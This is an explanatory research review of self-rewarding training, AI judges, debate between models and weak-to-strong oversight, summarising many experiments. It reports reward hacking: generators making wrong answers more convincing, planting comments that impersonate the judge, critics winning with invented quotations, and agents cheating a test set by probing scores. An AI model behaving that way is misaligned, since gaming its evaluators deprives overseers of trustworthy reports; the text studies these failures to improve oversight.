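In an invented example, half of a model's answers are correct, 30% contain an obvious slip and 20% count something twice. Its judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 10% of those with slips. The judge misses double counting and rates those answers as especially tidy, so it accepts all of them. In each round, the model learns to produce the three kinds of answer in the same proportions as they occur among the accepted answers.

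| Round | Correct | Obvious slip | Counted twice | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 68% |
| 1 | 66% | 4% | 29% | 89% |
| 2 | 67% | 0.5% | 33% | 93% |
| 3 | 65% | 0.1% | 35% | 93% |
| 10 | 47% | 0% | 53% | 95% |
| 20 | 23% | 0% | 77% | 98% |

Accuracy rises while the judge is removing slips, then falls once none are left. The judge's approval rises throughout, so someone who saw only the last column would think training was going well.

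The outcome depends on whether the judge accepts double counting as often as it accepts correct answers. If it accepted both 90% of the time, double counting would never disappear, and accuracy would settle at 71%. If it accepted double counting slightly less often, enough rounds would remove it. Retraining the judge on its own verdicts would not help, because nothing in those verdicts marks double counting as wrong.

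In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) gave a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model GSM8K problems in a format that left little room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Zhou had the model judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer those it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, the judge's approval rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy had gone from 20.9% to 20.2%. When the same procedure instead rewarded answers that matched the correct ones, approval did not rise in this way and accuracy improved by about 3 points.

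Training made the wrong answers more convincing, rather than simply making the judge more lenient. When Zhou had the original judge assess wrong answers, it accepted 65% of those from before training and 89% of those from after. Adding judges helps little if they miss the same errors. A panel of judges from three model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still passed 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44% before.

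The judge's approval rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so high accuracy limits the gap. When the model could reason at length and started at 84% accuracy, the gap after training was only about 9 points.

Zhou also found a change that nearly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was just told to work the problem out again. This worked because the judge could solve about 93% of these problems itself, whereas the generator, which was kept from reasoning at length, solved only about a fifth. The judge was using computation that the generator did not have. On a problem the judge cannot solve, the same procedure would mostly make it reject correct answers.

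### From self-rewarding models to J-Zero

Two methods from 2024 shaped this line of work. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, one model wrote several responses to each prompt, scored them and trained to prefer its highest-scoring response to its lowest-scoring one. The researchers hoped it would become a better judge as it became a better writer. *Self-Taught Evaluators* trained only the judge, using pairs of responses constructed so that the researchers already knew which was better. For example, the worse response might answer a slightly different question. The model judged these pairs and trained on the reasoning behind its correct verdicts, much as STaR trains a model on its solutions that reach the right answer.

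The field has since grown quickly, but the judge is still its weak point. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and concludes that self-rewarding loops "hack their own judges". It also finds that systems improve more when their verifiers are more reliable, with formal proof checkers the most reliable and a model's unaided judgment of itself the least.

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, tried to keep the judge improving without training it on its own scores. Their system has three parts. A challenger writes tasks, a solver answers them, and a judge gives each answer a number. The challenger and solver both start from the same Qwen3 base model, with four or eight billion parameters. Each round has three stages:

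1. **The challenger** trains to write tasks on which the solver scores badly, with penalties for repeated or malformed tasks.
2. **The solver** trains to score well on the tasks where the judge's scores for its answers vary most.
3. **The judge** trains on pairs of answers to tasks that the loop set aside, where the way each answer came about determines which one counts as better.

For the judge, let J(+) be its score for the answer labelled better and J(−) its score for the other. Training minimises

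log(1 + exp(J(−) − J(+)))

The loss is about 0.13 if the judge scores the better answer 2 points higher than the worse one, and about 2.13 if it scores the better answer 2 points lower. Training therefore adjusts the judge most strongly on pairs it ranks in the wrong order.

The pairs come from two sources. In role asymmetry, the solver and the challenger answer the same task, and the solver's answer counts as better because the solver practises answering tasks while the challenger only practises setting them. In subtask division, the challenger splits a task into three to five smaller ones, the solver answers each, and the challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt. Subtask division could therefore show the judge better answers than the solver can normally write.

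These labels are assumptions and can be wrong. Chu and colleagues checked them by asking Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that took no part in the training, which answer in each pair was better. It agreed with 88% of the role labels in the first round but about 66% later, when the tasks had become hard for both models. For subtask division, it agreed with 21% of the labels in the first round, more than 50% from the fourth round on, and 70% to 80% later. Since training used equal numbers of the two kinds of label, slightly more than half of the first-round labels were right by this standard.

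Even so, the four-billion-parameter solver improved for all ten rounds. To find out what training the judge contributed, Chu and colleagues ran the same loop with the judge frozen. The solver in that version kept up for about three rounds and then levelled off.

| Solver with four billion parameters | 11 verifiable benchmarks | 3 unverifiable benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
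| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero with a trained judge | 54.38 | 20.81 |

Freezing the judge lowered scores by 1.66 points on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and by 4.44 points on open-ended tasks, such as creative writing. Training with the frozen judge still produced more than 80% of the gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from practising against a fixed judge, and training the judge added to it.

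Chu and colleagues explain the plateau by saying that the solver had reached the limit of what the frozen judge could distinguish. But the solver's final score on the open-ended tasks was higher with a smaller frozen judge (19.58 with a three-billion-parameter judge, 16.37 with an eight-billion-parameter one). If the judge's ability set the limit, the smaller judge would normally stop progress sooner. The solver may instead have learned to exploit particular weaknesses of the larger judge. Other language models also scored these tasks, so part of the difference could reflect their preferences.

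### Gaining ability or keeping pace

A judge in such a loop could improve in two ways. It might learn to tell apart answers it couldn't before, or it might only adjust to the solver's latest habits, which would keep its scores useful for training without making it better at judging in general.

Chu and colleagues tested this on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs unrelated to the loop. The judge's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over the ten rounds. Adjusting to the solver would not obviously help the judge on unrelated pairs, so its judgment seems to have improved somewhat in general. The gain was largest on conversation, at 3.7 points, compared with 1.2 on mathematics and 0.3 on programming.

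The results suggest that the judge learned to give less weight to style. Accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, but fell slightly, from 97.4% to 96.7%, on easy pairs, where the better answer is also the more elaborate. Giving less weight to style would produce both changes, while learning to recognise new kinds of mistakes probably would not have lowered accuracy on easy pairs. If so, the judge is relying more on an assessment of content that it could already make, which is closer to eliciting an existing skill than to creating a new one.

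A stronger test would have the first and last judges rank the same answers from every round, with experts deciding the correct order. If the last judge did better only on recent answers, it had mainly kept pace with the solver, but if it also did better on early ones, it had become a better judge.

J-Zero also used more outside information than its name suggests. The judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, which its developers had already trained on a large collection of preferences. Although nobody labelled any pairs by hand, the labelling rules relied on the researchers' knowledge that practice and dividing a task into subtasks usually lead to better answers.

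### A good detector that failed as a reward

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. Li and Shi trained agents, models that act through tools, to finish tasks without breaking rules such as checking a precondition before acting. In one experiment, they trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to do customer service and penalized it for each violation. The penalties came either from a program that applied the rules or from the same model, acting as a critic of its own actions.

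Measured against the program, the critic caught every violation, and 94% of the actions it flagged were real violations. But using the critic as a source of reward achieved nothing.

| Source of the penalty | Violations per episode | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.38 ± 0.44 | 0.33 ± 0.47 |
| Critic that changes with the agent | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0 |
| Frozen critic | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0 |

The frozen critic failed in the same way, so the failure did not come from the critic changing during training. Li and Shi blame what they call its false-positive rate of about 6%. That figure is the share of the critic's flags that were wrong. A false-positive rate is the share of innocent actions that were flagged, which could be quite different. If 80 of 100 actions were violations, and the critic flagged all 80 plus 5 innocent actions, about 6% of its flags would be wrong, but its false-positive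 rate would be 25%, since it flagged 5 of the 20 innocent actions.

A few false alarms can strongly affect training that compares attempts within a group. Suppose none of 16 attempts breaks a rule but the critic flags one by mistake. DeepSeek's group scoring then gives that attempt a weight of −3.9 and each of the others +0.26, so the entire training signal comes from the mistake. At a false-alarm rate of 6% per attempt, about 63% of such groups would contain at least one mistake. The same critic would still look reliable when tested on a fixed set of actions.

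But Li and Shi's experiment does not establish that false alarms were the cause. A direct test would add the same proportion of random false alarms to the program's penalties and see whether training failed. The comparison is also small. A mean success of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47 matches three runs in which one succeeded completely and two failed, so even the program's penalties did not reliably teach the task.

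The pattern recurred on a simulated airline help desk, where many failures came from misunderstanding what the customer wanted. The critic, here a model with four billion parameters, predicted these failures with an F1 score of 0.63, compared with 0.23 for fixed rules. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. But when Li and Shi used the critic's verdicts in training, the agent's score fell from 0.01 to 0, while training on outcomes alone raised it from 0.09 to 0.50. This result is less surprising than the one in the other experiment, because an F1 score of 0.63 implies many more errors than the 6% there.

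J-Zero's frozen judge supported several rounds of progress, but this critic supported none. The judge had learned from many outside preferences before the loop began, while the critic was just the agent itself with a different prompt. The agent in the customer-service experiment also failed nearly every task at the start, so it had few successes to learn from.

### What a closed loop can supply

The data-processing inequality limits information, but many useful answers need no new information. The rules of sudoku and the numbers printed in a grid determine its solution, so a model that knows the rules can find the solution by working longer. It cannot work out who won an election held after its training ended. Song and colleagues' results show this difference, with a large gain on sudoku for their most capable Qwen-2 model and almost none on trivia.

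A loop can thus supply more computation. A model can sample 50 answers, keep the best by its own standard and learn to give that answer on the first try. A loop can also break a task into parts, which may help because a model that fails at the whole task may manage each part. But in J-Zero's first rounds, the combined answers were usually worse than the single attempts, so decomposition helps only a solver that can already handle the parts.

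Self-training can also make a model more consistent. If a critic objects to a path check in one program and accepts the same check in another, at least one verdict must be wrong. The critic can find the contradiction without help, but the contradiction alone does not show which verdict is wrong. Training on its most common verdict will make the critic consistently right about some flaws and consistently wrong about others.

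*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) therefore argues that a loop must test its proposals against something other than the model's current habits, such as whether a program runs or an equation holds. He and colleagues found early evidence for this. When they rewarded a model using checks that are easier than the task itself, it kept improving without the collapse that followed rewards for confidence or agreement. Such checks can correct the model's mistaken reasoning, but only on questions that computation can settle.

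A critic that understands how programs compare text might find the flaw in the path check by thinking longer or examining one line at a time. If the flaw depended on an undocumented change in the server's file system, the critic would not find it in any number of rounds. Someone would have to run the program on that server or tell the critic about the change.

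## Critics trained against an opponent

A critic that trains only on its own judgments cannot learn about the flaws it misses. An opponent could help by looking for them. If a generator earns a reward whenever it gets a flawed solution past the critic, it will produce more of the flaws the critic misses, and the critic will get practice on the cases it handles worst.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a related contest for supervising models more capable than the people overseeing them. Two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge, and each earns a reward for winning. They expected the contest to provide a "natural curriculum", because a player facing a random opponent only has to be slightly better than random to win, and each player's task gets harder as the other improves.

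### How a game can go beyond its judge

The proposal depends on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose a player claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168, and the judge can only add and check whether a single number is prime. The player must split the total into a count for each half of the range. Since the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong. The opponent picks that half, the player splits its count again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check without counting the primes.

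For a single round of criticism, let H(q, x, y) be 1 if the judge accepts the answer x to the question q after reading the criticism y. The generator can be sure of winning if

there is an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y

A good answer has to survive the best possible criticism. Irving and colleagues prove that a fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE if the players always find the best moves and the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory. Without an opponent, the same judge could settle only problems whose solutions it can check directly. The proof also assumes that the judge applies its rule without error.

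Self-play's best-known successes are in board games. Irving and colleagues note that AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, fits their debate scheme, with the rules of Go as the judge. The rules give the same score however confident or aggressive a player seems, so a player can win more only by playing better. Human and language-model judges make mistakes, and players trained to win will exploit them whenever that is easier than being right. A critic that wins more debates may therefore have become better at finding flaws or only at persuasion.

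Their own small experiment avoided much of this problem. An honest player and a liar, who had to commit to one false answer, argued about which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels they chose to reveal. It identified 88.9% of digits this way, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not invent any, whereas a critic writing in ordinary language can invent a flaw.

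Training against an opponent does not get around the data-processing inequality either. If the generator and critic are copies of one model, neither has information that the other lacks, and only the judge can add more. The contest adds a search for cases that the critic gets wrong, which can miss errors that both copies share. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) cites a parallel from software testing. Tests written after a program tend to copy its faults, and caught 14% of them, compared with 25% for tests written independently.

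### Debaters trained to win

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported an early positive result in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained Llama-3-8B to debate questions about short stories, with two copies defending different answers. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the speeches and the story passages they quoted. The debater first trained on debates by people and by GPT-4, then on pairs of its own speeches, where it learned to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the answer it defended.

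On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with versions from before the last stage of training. Training rewarded the debaters only for winning, never for the judge's accuracy. A model trained to persuade the judge without an opponent, a setup known as consultancy, also became more persuasive, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

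To see why debate helped, Arnesen and colleagues varied what the judge could read.

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model arguing for one answer | 68% |
| Arguments for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Arguments for both answers together, with no replies | 75% |
| A debate in which each side can reply | 77% |

Hearing both sides accounts for 7 of the 9 points between the first row and the last, which leaves at most 2 for the replies. The judge was also just as accurate when each side gave a single speech and could not reply. Training nearly doubled the number of words the debaters quoted from the story, so they probably helped the judge mainly by showing it more evidence. There is little sign that they learned to find flaws in each other's arguments.

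### Debate in front of a frozen judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on harder problems and with much more capable models. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a model's verdicts as the reward. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both generator and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed frozen and could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

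The problems were similar to AIME problems. The generator wrote a solution, the critic wrote a short critique, and the judge read both and decided whether the final answer was correct. The judge did this eight times for each debate. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the generator, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

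At its best point in training, the generator solved 74.7% of held-out problems with debate and 72.6% when the judge read its solutions without a critique. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point difference comes from four runs with debate and three without. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis overstates the certainty of the result, because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

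More importantly, accuracy with debate levelled off near its peak and stayed there, whereas without a critic it fell while the reward kept rising, as in the earlier example of a judge that approves double counting. In work without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy stays near its peak is much safer to use.

To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

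MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well a judge's verdicts match the truth, based on the numbers of correct and wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. If 60 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 54 of the correct answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, its MCC is 0.62. If the generator then learns to get 32 of the wrong answers accepted instead of 12, the judge's approval rate rises from 66% to 86%, but its MCC falls to 0.14. In the experiment, MCC fell steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one.

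Without a critic, the generator learned crude tricks. By the time training was 30% complete, it was inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic in about 90% of solutions. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the generator didn't develop the same tricks, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the run. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to accept longer arguments. In a post about the same work, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the generator's accuracy collapsed in these runs. A drawback of the limit is that a subtle error can take more than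 150 words to explain.

They also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. A single critique protected this weaker judge much less well. Letting the generator reply to the critique brought the judge's accuracy almost back to the normal judge's level, even though both sides resorted to capital letters and accusations, and the critic often made up quotations.

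### A reliable judge without a better critic

Kenton and colleagues showed that an opponent can keep a weaker judge's verdicts useful as a reward. They measured the generator's accuracy and the judge's reliability, but not how many real flaws the critic explained before and after training, so they did not show that the critic learned to find flaws it couldn't find before.

The critic got better at winning during roughly the first quarter of training, when later versions beat the same generator more often than earlier ones did. But its reward encouraged it to object to every solution. If a solution is correct and the critic says so, all eight verdicts will probably favour the generator and the critic will get nothing. If it quibbles and wins two of them, it gets 0.25. Once the generator is right about 75% of the time, about three quarters of the critic's practice is attacking correct solutions.

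As a result, the critic conceded often early in training but rarely by the end, although its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. Some of its objections identified steps the generator had skipped, while others were about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this because they plan to discard the critic after training and use only the generator's first answer. In their view, a critic that lies still serves its purpose if the generator learns to give correct answers. That may be reasonable for training a generator, but an overseer who wants to use the critic on new work needs to trust its objections.

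Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic directly on correct answers, against a frozen generator. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well, which they take as evidence that it already had the ability. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change.

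Saunders and colleagues found a similar gap between noticing a flaw and explaining it, but here a good explanation could also fail because the judge ignored it. The critics that Wu and Raghunathan trained with reference solutions received a target for every token, which is much more detailed feedback than the single noisy score Kenton's critic received for the whole critique.

In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss, the generator became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. The critic condemned correct and incorrect solutions alike in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. The generator could still improve because training compares attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, most correct solutions go unrewarded,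 but correct solutions still score higher on average than wrong ones.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference in results partly to the problems, most of which Wells and colleagues' model could solve before training. The two results may conflict less than they seem, since Kenton's critic also overwhelmed the judge until Kenton and colleagues limited the length of its critiques. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report that incentives also went wrong in a more elaborate form of debate, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

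### Whether the critic has to train

If most of the benefit comes from having any critic, training it may be unnecessary. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) without training any models. For each of 28 questions in programming, logic puzzles and formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every solution-critique pair. The researchers could then simulate a better critic by choosing the most damaging of several critiques, and a better generator by choosing the solution that held up best under critique.

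Choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made programming answers more convincing but less accurate. Adding an ordinary critique reversed this. Replacing that critique with the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no difference in any of the three areas. Arcadia Alignment says whether to optimise the critic is unresolved, because the method cannot reliably detect small effects with so few questions.

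The method is also a weak substitute for training. Choosing the best of ten critiques makes any given critique at most ten times as likely, so one that the model writes once in 10,000 attempts would appear no more than once in 1,000. The method can therefore test whether surfacing the critic's more damaging objections helps, but not what a critic with new abilities would add. The generator also carries nothing over from one question to the next, whereas a generator in training can learn a trick that works against the same critic across questions.

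Several experiments that did train models suggest that a critic works better if it keeps changing. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic. *RLAC* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator and critic against each other on factual writing and programming, and found changing critics more effective than fixed ones. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a frozen verifier made more errors as the generator improved, while updating both together reduced its errors. That verifier was the generator's partner, not its opponent, so the benefit may come from the checker keeping up with the generator, as J-Zero's trained judge did, rather than from competition.

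### When a judge can use a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines when a critique improves a judge's verdicts, again without training. In each of five model pairs, the stronger model wrote and criticised answers and the weaker one judged them. The baseline was consultancy, in which the judge hears only the generator defending its answer. Scores are macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores on correct and wrong answers. The last column shows how often the judge had checked the answer for itself, based on a review of its correct verdicts.

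| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with debate | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
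| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairs, though the gain in the first fell to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt. In those pairs, the critic was clearly better at classifying answers than the judge alone. In the other two, the critic and the judge were about equally good, so the judge had nothing to gain from the critic's arguments. The judge also tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them.

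The generation-verification gap did not predict which pairs would benefit. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them. A critic has to be better than the judge, and being better at criticism than at solving is not enough. There were only five pairs, and the two conditions held or failed together in each, so the experiment cannot separate them from each other or from the models' general ability.

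Where debate helped, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's own. The critic's skill at classifying answers seems to have limited how well those judges could do. Later replies added nothing, as in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment. The apparent limit is a reason to train the critic, even though Arcadia Alignment found little benefit from optimising it, provided that training improves the critic's judgment and not only its persuasiveness.

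### A game with a firmer referee

One way to stop a critic from winning by persuasion is to take the decision away from the judge. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, did this with a game about single steps in mathematical solutions. Both players started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A round of the game runs as follows:

1. A "sneaky generator" takes a correct step from another model's solution and rewrites it with a subtle error.
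2. That other model, the solver, finishes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one.
3. The altered step counts as an error only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one.
4. The critic reads the altered step. If it detects the error, it gets +1 and the sneaky generator gets −1. If it misses the error, the rewards are reversed.

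The critic also trains on correct steps, so it can't win by objecting to everything. The solver's success rate replaces the judge's opinion, which brings the game closer to Go, but measuring that rate still requires problems with known answers. When the researchers stopped penalising the sneaky generator for harmless alterations, the share of its alterations that made the solver fail fell to 12.1%, below the 21.5% measured before training.

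Chen and colleagues tested the critic on three sets of steps that people had marked as correct or wrong. Each score is the average of the critic's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong steps.

| Test set | Before the game | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 70.8% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| PRM800K | 71.0% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| DeltaBench | 54.9% | 58.8% | 60.5% |

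This is better evidence of an improved critic than the debate experiments provide, because it measures the critic's own verdicts against human labels. But the gains came mostly from fewer false alarms, which make a critic more useful without extending the range of flaws it can find. On PRM800K, the share of errors caught rose only from 74.2% to 76.9%, while the share of correct steps accepted rose from 67.8% to 74.8%. On DeltaBench, which contains much longer reasoning, the critic caught fewer errors after training (52.8%, down from 64.0%), and its score rose only because it raised far fewer false alarms.

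The opponent's contribution is also uncertain. In the first round, the sneaky generator had learned only from examples and had not yet trained against the critic. That round produced 6.0 of the 6.9 points gained on ProcessBench, so most of the improvement there came from practice on planted errors rather than from an adapting opponent. On PRM800K, however, most of the gain came in the second round.

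The natural curriculum did not appear by itself either. After one round, the sneaky generator fooled the updated critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered the critic's ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues got the improvement shown in the table by pairing the trained generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. A critic learns little from an opponent that is too weak, just as a model learns nothing from a reward when every attempt succeeds.

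Before the game began, the critic had also trained on about 21,800 critiques. A distilled reasoning model wrote them, GPT-4 shortened them, and the researchers filtered them using human labels. Chen and colleagues did not measure how often the starting critic could explain each flaw over many attempts, so the game may only have made an existing skill more reliable.

The finished critic could nevertheless help a solver more than four times its size. Qwen2.5-32B solved 78.0% of MATH500 problems alone and 83.0% when the critic checked each step and had the solver rewrite any step that seemed wrong, up to five times. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the solver's score rose from 14.4% to 17.7%, a difference of about one problem.

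## If training only surfaces skill: how far an overseer can rise

Suppose that training never does more than make a model's occasional successes reliable. The overseer's base model then limits how good it can become. Take a set of flawed programs and let the base critic review each one k times, where k is the largest number of attempts that still counts as practical. If it explains the flaw at least once in 70% of the programs, ideal training could bring it to about 70% on the first attempt, but no further:

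trained critic's pass@1 ≤ base critic's pass@k

Here pass@k counts correct explanations of flaws, not solved problems.

If the overseer and the generator start from the same base model and both get thorough training, they draw on the same abilities, so the overseer can match the generator's general ability but not exceed it. An overseer that specialises might still do better in a narrow area. One with a weaker base model remains less capable than the generator, except where checking is easier than doing, since a model can learn to verify work it could never produce.

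That exception applies to some tasks much more than others. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modelled oversight as games between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and rated both on the Elo scale used in chess. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent scores about 9% of the possible points on average. With a 400-point gap in general ability, the estimated success rate of oversight was 51.7% in debate, but 10.0% in a game about finding backdoors in code and 9.4% in a game called Wargames. These rates fell further for stronger systems.

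### What surfacing is worth

An overseer limited to its base model's existing skills may still be far more useful than the base model. Suppose a base critic has a 5% chance of explaining a certain flaw on each attempt. Its chance of explaining the flaw at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

But someone has to pick out the true comment. On average, 20 attempts produce one. Suppose the other 19 are all false objections, and a filter keeps 90% of true comments and 10% of false ones. The programmer still reads about two false comments for every true one, and the chance that a true comment gets through drops to 60%. If the critic also objects every time to a sound program, the programmer gets only false comments, about two on average.

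Training can remove both the extra attempts and the sorting. If it raises the critic's success rate from 5% to 64% per attempt, one attempt is as likely to produce a true comment as 20 were before. Checking 10,000 programs then takes 10,000 attempts instead of 200,000, and nobody has to sort through 20 comments per program. The sorting happens during training instead, on problems where tests or reference solutions can identify the true comments. The initial 5% success rate gives the training loop plenty of true comments to reinforce.

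### Weak supervisors and strong students

Bringing out a skill also requires less from a supervisor than teaching it. A model that can write complicated code probably has some knowledge of whether the code does what the user asked. To turn that model into an overseer, a supervisor may only need to convey which question to answer, and labels that are often wrong may be enough for that.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea with models from the GPT-4 family. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. Weak-to-strong generalization means that the larger model, the student, becomes more accurate than its supervisor. To find the student's ceiling, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels. They then calculated the performance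 gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the same model trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when its supervisor was roughly at GPT-2's level. It recovered nearly 80% when training also rewarded it for confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the supervisor's labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors but sometimes more than 40% from supervisors closer to their own size. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task most like an overseer's.

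The students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the training examples once. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate human errors more easily than these students imitated a small model's. The students' pre-training data also included human-level work on such tasks, whereas superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out.

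Later theory helps explain when the method works. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves for an idealised case that pre-training lets a student surpass its supervisor if the supervisor's systematic bias is small enough. The kind of error matters as well as the amount, because a student can filter out errors it cannot represent but inherits the rest. In an example from *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in both cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

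Elicitation may not account for the whole gain. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. Training on weak labels raised the students' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, while training on correct labels raised it to 86.3%. On questions that the supervisor got right but the model trained on correct labels got wrong, the students trained on weak labels were right 42% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of it could be chance, since Burns and colleagues had turned these tasks into questions with two possible answers. Any knowledge the supervisor did pass on came from outside the student, as reference solutions do for a critic.

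### Recovering almost the whole gap

Better methods have since recovered much more of the gap, at least on small models. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a predictor to estimate from the supervisor's internal activations which of its labels are correct, and keeps only those. Each student then supervises the next, larger one.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to use a supervisor with half a billion parameters to train a four-billion-parameter student to predict which chat answers people prefer. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

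That figure probably overstates how well the agents' method would work elsewhere. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were effectively tuning their methods on the test set. Some also found ways to cheat, such as changing one prediction at a time to learn the correct label from the change in score. When the researchers tried two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and programming, one worked on both and the other failed on programming. With Anthropic's production training system, a third idea improved Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

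Even a PGR of 1 would only mean that the student does as well as it would with correct labels. Under the elicitation view, weak supervision could turn a strong base model into an overseer at that model's own level but no higher, which could still be well above the level of the people or models that supplied the labels.

### Elicitation without labels

If the strong model already has the relevant concept, it might not need a supervisor's labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM), in which a model labels a set of examples and then trains on its own labels. The method searches for labels with a high score on

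α × sum of log P(label | its example, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels follow one concept. The second penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to a mathematics problem as correct. Without this penalty, the search can end up giving every example the same label. The number α sets the balance between the terms. The search starts from about eight random labels, then adds and revises labels to raise the score.

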